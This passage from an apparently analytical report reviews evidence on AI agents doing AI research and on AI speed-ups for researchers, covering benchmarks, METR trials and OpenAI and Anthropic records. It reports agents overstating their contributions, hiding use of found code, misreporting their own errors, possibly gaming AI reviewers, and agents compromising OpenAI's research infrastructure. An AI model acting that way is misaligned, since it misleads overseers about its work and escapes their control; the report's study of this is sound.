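The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these mechanisms contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Few of the statements were plainly false, but a reader who trusted the write-ups would have believed that each model had invented something. Owen and Bye had to check every claim. A company that delegated research to such agents would have to do the same, which would use up some of the time it hoped to save.

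This looks inconsistent with the honesty of the Opus agents in the shadow evaluations. The two studies used different models, but the agents also had different incentives. An agent that needs a higher number can get one by repeating a run, while an agent that writes for a sceptical reviewer gains more from admitting its limitations. Neither study tested whether incentives explain the difference.

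Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not have to invent anything. Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It searched the supplied code for the name "SDPO" but did not mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but no model in any version of the test matched the original result, so having the right idea was not enough. One badly chosen setting can make a training method fail, and an agent that abandons an idea after a few bad runs will discard good methods along with bad ones. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the same mistake.

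InnovationEval covers only one invention, SDPO, which is hard to match. People tried many other techniques in the same period that never became known, and a typical researcher given 3,000 processor hours would probably not have matched SDPO either. The 15% is best read as a comparison with a successful human invention, not with average human performance.

### Picking the better proposal

Researchers often call skill at choosing problems and methods "taste". *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. An answer counted as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers.

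It was difficult to get reliable judgements from people. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored the proposals for each research question from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Afterwards, they agreed on 68% of those they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the judgements on these pairs 77% of the time.

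Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would match or beat Fable 5's score roughly once in 25 attempts, and the best of several models will look a little better than it is, as with the best of several training runs. The test is therefore only weak evidence that Fable 5 can do this. It did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it.

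Almost every model that Baig and colleagues tested scored within the range that guessing could plausibly produce. Each model's score also has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank them. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general agent tasks, but they showed no sign of that strength on this test.

The labels also have a weakness, because nobody carried out the proposed projects. If the researchers were wrong about which would succeed, a model with better judgement would lose points for disagreeing with them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing AI proposals with what researchers went on to do. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the test compared with papers from 2026. The models chose many of the same tasks and general methods as the human researchers, but rarely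 proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success. The AI proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings, so the experts didn't seem to think the models had found better ideas that people had overlooked.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers and records where models consistently differ from the authors, without treating the human choice as correct. The models repeatedly chose steps that would scale a result up or show that it holds more generally. Those are safe ways to extend a paper, but a research programme that did nothing else would rarely open a new subject.

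### An exception: choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower skill and got a very different result. The test gives a model, called the Researcher, a research problem and a way of scoring solutions. The Researcher decides which experiment to run and what to conclude from the result, but it never writes the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out each experiment and reports back, so differences in coding ability can't affect the comparison much.

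The eight tasks include choosing training text and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run had up to 40 hours on one processor. The team recruited 24 human experts, paid them to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours, and gave them the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The measure is a compute multiplier:

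multiplier = expert's processor hours / model's processor hours,

where both numbers refer to reaching the same score. If the expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model gets there after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human experts. The figure for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

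Final scores grew much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be right because scores usually improve slowly late in a run, so a model can reach the expert's result in half the time and still finish only slightly ahead. The three-month doubling is real progress in getting more out of limited compute, but it doesn't mean the quality of results doubled that quickly. The tasks are secret, to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check how closely they resemble research at an AI company.

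Still, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents simply lack judgement. Designing an experiment and interpreting the result are what the Opus 4.8 agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. Part of the difference is probably that Opus 5.5 is a newer model. Quick scores must also help. In TasteVal, an agent that pursues a bad idea sees its score stop improving within hours, while the persona agent had no such signal. InnovationEval had a score too, but its agents started from a strong existing method and had to match a successful invention, whereas TasteVal's agents had to match an expert's work over a few days and had much more room for improvement.

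### A research institute's ordinary work

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its own staff do, which range from planning research projects to designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of those standards on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the result of every task. The 65% may overstate how close the models are to doing this work acceptably, since they may have met mostly the easier standards.

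Judgement matters even in routine research work. In a small pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Any researcher can set a limit too low, but a careful one would suspect the set-up before announcing a discovery. As in *IdeaTaste*, the models acting as researchers were better at suggesting promising directions than at turning them into experiments that somebody could run.

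The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of ability. None met the employee standard. However, removing solved tasks from the test will make progress look slower than it is. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and now partly automates that step.

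### Model, scaffold, budget or judgement

A shortage of money or computing power doesn't explain the failures well. The Opus agents left more than half their credits unspent. Agents can also use very large amounts of computing power productively when they have a score to aim at. Hugging Face gave an agent 11,000 processor hours to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent raised the average score from 58.8% to 62.8%, beating a mixture that people had developed using more than 200,000 processor hours. It also showed what looks a lot like research judgement when it ran experiments to challenge the team's earlier findings and uncovered flaws in the benchmarks.

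The scaffold is more to blame, at least for the lost instructions. OpenClaw had a bug that forced the team to reset the agent's session fourteen times in the table study and five times in the persona study, and each reset erased some of what the agent had learned. A commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's essay noted that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. But the two studies failed in much the same way, even though the table study had nearly three times as many resets. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in Codex, which re-read the instructions at every turn. When the team asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold using logs from pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, which was the same error it was supposed to fix.

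Results clearly depend on the model. Opus 4.8 did much worse in pilot runs with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, skimming the literature and handing in unreadable papers within a few days. Some weaknesses have persisted, however. *InnovatorBench* had already found impatience, poor resource management and overreliance on standard patterns of reasoning in older models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5.

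The most likely explanation is that agents have learned to judge their work well where they get quick feedback, but much less well where they don't. That would explain the good results in TasteVal and the poor ones in the shadow evaluations, though nobody has yet run the same model through both tests. It is unclear how much this weakness would slow AI progress, since companies can still improve many things that they know how to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to bring faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but not an intelligence explosion.

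### Could AI reviewers teach the skill?

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations noticed many of the faults human graders later found. The agent's own reviewer called the persona traits "hand-picked", as Africa did. It also warned that failing with six signals did not prove that no signal could work, which was Nguyen's main objection. Kirgis and colleagues infer that models may be better at recognising bad research than at producing good research. If so, a company could use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a verifier rewards its better attempts. A reliable AI reviewer could be the verifier for work that has no automatic score.

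There is little evidence that the reviewers are reliable. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. The agents' own reviewer was also too lenient, usually choosing "weak reject" where the human graders were far harsher. It listed fatal problems next to trivial ones without making clear which mattered. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. An agent trained to get high ratings from such a reviewer might learn to write more caveats or to find the most lenient reviewer. The reruns in InnovationEval suggest that it would find any such weakness quickly.

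Choosing a project may be harder to teach than improving a finished paper. A reviewer can compare a finished paper's conclusions with its evidence, but has to predict the evidence for a proposal, which the models could hardly do on *TASTE*. Feedback on the choice of project is also expensive. A thousand practice projects at $3,000 each would cost $3 million in model credits alone. A large AI company could afford that, but each project could take days, and a model learning to program can make thousands of attempts in that time.

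Training on tasks like those in TasteVal takes fewer resources, because they reward good experiments with a measured result, without needing a reviewer's opinion. It is unknown whether a model trained on them would also learn when to give up on a question that has no score. The AI reviewers would be easier to test. Someone could give them the two human papers and the agents' versions, with the names removed, and see whether they can tell which ones the experts would accept.

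## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

An agent that can't finish a research project alone may still save researchers a lot of time. Measuring the savings requires comparing similar work done with and without AI, which has become harder as people have come to depend on it. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, whose work overlaps with the coding part of AI research.

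### Slower with AI

METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers who had worked on large, established open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed bugs they wanted to fix and features they wanted to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

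The developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could change how long a task took but not which tasks they did. In studies that count lines of code or finished changes, AI can raise the count without speeding up the work, because it can make code longer or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they weren't simply bad at judging time.

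Becker and colleagues looked for causes in screen recordings and interviews. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge about the projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. These explanations are tentative, and the result may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

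The slowdown result is out of date because much better models have replaced the ones in the trial. The gap between how fast participants thought they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because many newer estimates rely on people's own impressions. But the trial measured that gap in only 16 people, so it can't be used to correct survey results by a fixed amount.

### Developers who would not work without AI

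METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues no longer trusted its results (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). AI seemed to cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the apparent saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

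The main problem was missing data, partly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. When METR (2026) surveyed the participants, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving a single task out of a study can hide the whole speedup from AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves out the long task, the other nine take 18 hours either way, and AI appears to make no difference.

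METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial found, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it speeds them up, because those in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time.

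METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task is closer to AI research than those in the earlier trials, but it is only one task, and it has an obvious score. The pilot also compares two models, so it can't show how much either speeds people up compared with working without AI.

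### Speed and value

People also choose different work when they have AI, so one person can have several uplifts. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), each of which takes an hour. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

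The work done in a day before AI would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The work done in an eight-hour day with AI would have taken 12 hours without it, an uplift of 1.5. The increase in value is normally between the two. For example, if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of 1.41. The gap between the two uplifts widens as AI improves. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the uplifts become 1.67 and 3, and value rises by a factor of 2.24.

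METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, which gave time savings of roughly 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift, partly because the language model's estimates tended to be too high. Savings can also look very large when they include what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In one small sample, a staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI. The person with the largest savings also ran more than two main agents at once on average, which the 2025 trial was not designed to capture.

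In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked technical workers about speed and value separately. Between February and April, it collected usable answers from 349 people, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. On speed, METR asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI. On value, it asked how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

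The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to be higher than value, because someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI can report a speed uplift of 3.9, even if nobody needed the website and AI helped with nothing else. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

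On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. These figures may still be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It was able to check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

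### From eight times the code to twice the research

Companies can count code without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a METR note from July, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research this implies. The simplest version of the model is

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

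where β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median answer from people he asked. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This version assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa also tried other values for the elasticity of substitution, the same measure economists use for labour and compute.

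| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers spend less time coding and have far more time for everything else, but AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same increase. Kwa also modelled AI helping less with the most important code, which gave an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5.

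The result is much more sensitive to what the eightfold figure measures. AI may use more lines of code to do the same work. In the 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's central figure, gives a real increase of 4.4-fold and lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Much of the new code may also have little value. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single check. The model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research, but they may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

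The estimate depends just as much on the share of work that is coding. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, the same formula gives an uplift of 2, and if it took a quarter, 1.7. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but keeps it at one half throughout. AI probably helps with other work too. If it makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

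METR's staff disagree about the conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on both trials, thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible but that Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush's objection is strong because neither assumption is extreme, and outsiders can't check them without seeing Anthropic's code. Even an uplift of 2.83 would speed up overall progress only about 1.8-fold under the labour-and-compute formula described earlier.

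### More code, fewer extra releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold rise to AI. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate a gain that grows with use, though. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by more as they used it more. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many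 new projects, so most companies would probably gain less.

The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request got larger. But the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

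In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of the production process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work independently.

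| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the later steps depend on human effort that AI can't easily replace, and estimate an elasticity of only 0.25. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms, where AI agents led to longer code reviews and more requests for revision.

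These results are a reason to be cautious about Kwa's estimate, because the amount of code can grow much faster than the number of finished products. For the GitHub developers, the square-root formula would give about four times the output from 17.3 times the code, but releases rose by 30%. The comparison is imperfect because some releases contain more than others, and researchers often write code for a single experiment and never release it.

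### Taking away the person instead of the AI

Together, these studies make it likely that AI now speeds up much coding work, but that the gain in valuable output is smaller than the speedup people estimate for themselves. They provide much less information about AI researchers, because none randomly assigned staff at a leading AI company to work with or without AI, and most measured programming rather than the choice of experiments.

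These studies also can't show that AI can do research on its own, because people take part in every comparison and only the AI changes. The developers in METR's trials chose their tasks, decided when the code was good enough and answered reviewers' comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written by the end, but the company still employed the developers, so the study can't show how much output would have fallen without them.

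Uplift also becomes harder to interpret as people do less. If someone types one instruction and comes back the next day to a finished program, dividing the human time saved by the human time spent can give a figure in the hundreds. If nobody is involved, the time spent is zero and the ratio is undefined. A very high figure could mean that AI can almost work alone, or that it quickly built something nobody needed.

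METR could run a more direct test on its fixed task by adding a third group of runs, in which Fable 5 would get the same script and goal with no person involved, and scoring the results the same way. If the model did as well alone, the participants had added nothing on that task, although METR would still have chosen the task.

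## Records from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have records that no outside trial can reproduce, such as records of how often their agents finish the tasks researchers give them and how well their unreleased models perform. Both companies published some of these figures in 2026. Anthropic also let METR study a much larger collection of records, most of which is still secret.

### Claude's share of the work

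Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was a few per cent. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code that never went into production.

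The eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, which Kwa (2026) tried to convert into research output, comes from the same account. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the timing suggests that Claude caused the rise. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 once Claude could work alone for longer.

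In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The savings on some individual tasks look far larger. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes made its service more reliable but did not save four years of research time.

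Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code completes a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks are open-ended in a weaker sense than those in the shadow evaluations. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and the engineer didn't know why. Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours, which would have taken a person two or three days. Although the cause was unknown, anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing. A separate copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and it may have missed the same mistakes as the copy that did the work.

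Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a gain in real training. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

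The account also gives figures for the weak-to-strong project described earlier, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. In about a week, two people closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

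### Advice after a wrong turn

Anthropic's most direct test of research judgement used 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

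These are comparisons with known mistakes, so even a mediocre adviser could do well. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher asking for advice doesn't know which kind of moment it is. If both kinds were equally common, a model that scored 64% and 20% would win 42% of comparisons overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, although with 129 cases chance could account for part of it.

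Favaro and Clark accept that Claude remains much weaker than people at choosing goals, and that today's training methods may never close the gap. They argue that this may matter less than it seems, because fundamentally new designs, such as the transformer that underlies today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which is work that Claude does well.

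This is a good argument that research can speed up without better judgement, but a weaker one that the speed-up will be large, because Anthropic has already run into limits. Engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck. Employees also have far more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose between them.

### Three agent-workdays for every human one

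OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

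By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, its agents had run for less total time than its people worked. The figure measures running time, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" per human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once. These hours count whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent in the Muon study might count for two and a half workdays on this measure, though it spent most of that time waiting for training runs.

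Ranked by agent use, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its compute had also grown considerably since 2025.

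OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This share is a poor measure of influence, since a plan takes far fewer words than a program, but its small size is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the direction.

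Some of the most convincing evidence comes from OpenAI's internal help desks, because researchers weren't deciding whether to ask for help in order to improve a productivity figure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another one staffed by people. The decline suggests that agents have taken over real troubleshooting work, though it doesn't show how much research time this saved.

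Agents also became more successful at longer tasks between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI could include only tasks whose outcome it could determine, which probably excluded many of the vaguest ones.

A company loses some of the time its agents save if it has to contain and monitor them. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

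Both companies have an interest in how people read these figures. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its account while preparing to sell shares to the public, and that it also urged an industry-wide pause. OpenAI published its September account alongside an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Evidence of rapid progress can attract investors and support a case for regulation. It can also bring unwelcome restrictions, so the companies may also have reason to understate it. They include many caveats and alone decide which measures to publish, so selective publication is more likely than inflated figures.

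### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can check for selective publication only if it sees the unpublished records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) shows that METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding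 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

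METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also acknowledges some pressure not to criticise redactions, because it could lose access to companies in future if it did. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

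### How the capability index works

METR's public evidence depends mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The basic idea is that a model's score on a test depends on how able the model is and how hard the test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose common scale led to Epoch AI's index, express this as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of results. No model has to take every test, as long as the models have enough tests in common. A model's score on the index is its value of C, converted to a convenient scale. Anthropic's version includes internal results, so it can cover models that outsiders have never used.

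The formula also shows why the index gets less reliable as models improve. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one at 160 scores 88%, one at 170 scores 98% and one at 180 scores 99.8%. Going from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points to the score, while going from 170 to 180 adds less than two. A few errors in the test's answer key could hide a gain that small. METR notes that models are increasingly reaching the top of Anthropic's benchmarks.

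To measure how much progress in Anthropic's models had sped up, METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, though this estimate depends a good deal on the choice of data and method.

| Analysis | Recent slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate before the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
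| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low for Anthropic.

Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. dprkay also suspects that two of the internal data points are versions of models Anthropic had already released, in which case they add less independent evidence than they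 seem to. Progress got faster on either reading, but a jump that came from training a larger kind of model might not happen again.

### The 80% that METR attributes to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though it calls that figure substantially uncertain. It reached the estimate partly by ruling out an obvious alternative: it is confident that the cause was not faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. It also drew on the interviews, staff surveys and speed-up analyses. METR gives other causes more weight in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

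Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a speed-up of about 1.7-fold due to AI. Splitting a doubling of the pace into 2^0.8 (1.74) for AI and 2^0.2 (1.15) for everything else reproduces this figure. With all developers included, the pace rose only 1.4-fold, and the same split would give AI a factor of 1.3.

The 1.7-fold speed-up is compatible with some of the earlier estimates of uplift. If progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, labour would have to become about 2.6 times as productive to produce it. Kwa's central estimate, based on the amount of code, was 2.5. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, because both figures start from Anthropic's data. Kwa's estimate also applies to an earlier quarter.

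METR's result is harder to reconcile with one of Anthropic's own estimates. The company had written that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about fortyfold given the reported uplift of four. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted the fourfold figure, but also expected a fortyfold gain in labour to produce much more than a doubling. METR's assessment supports the second point, unless productivity at Anthropic rose enormously between the spring and October.

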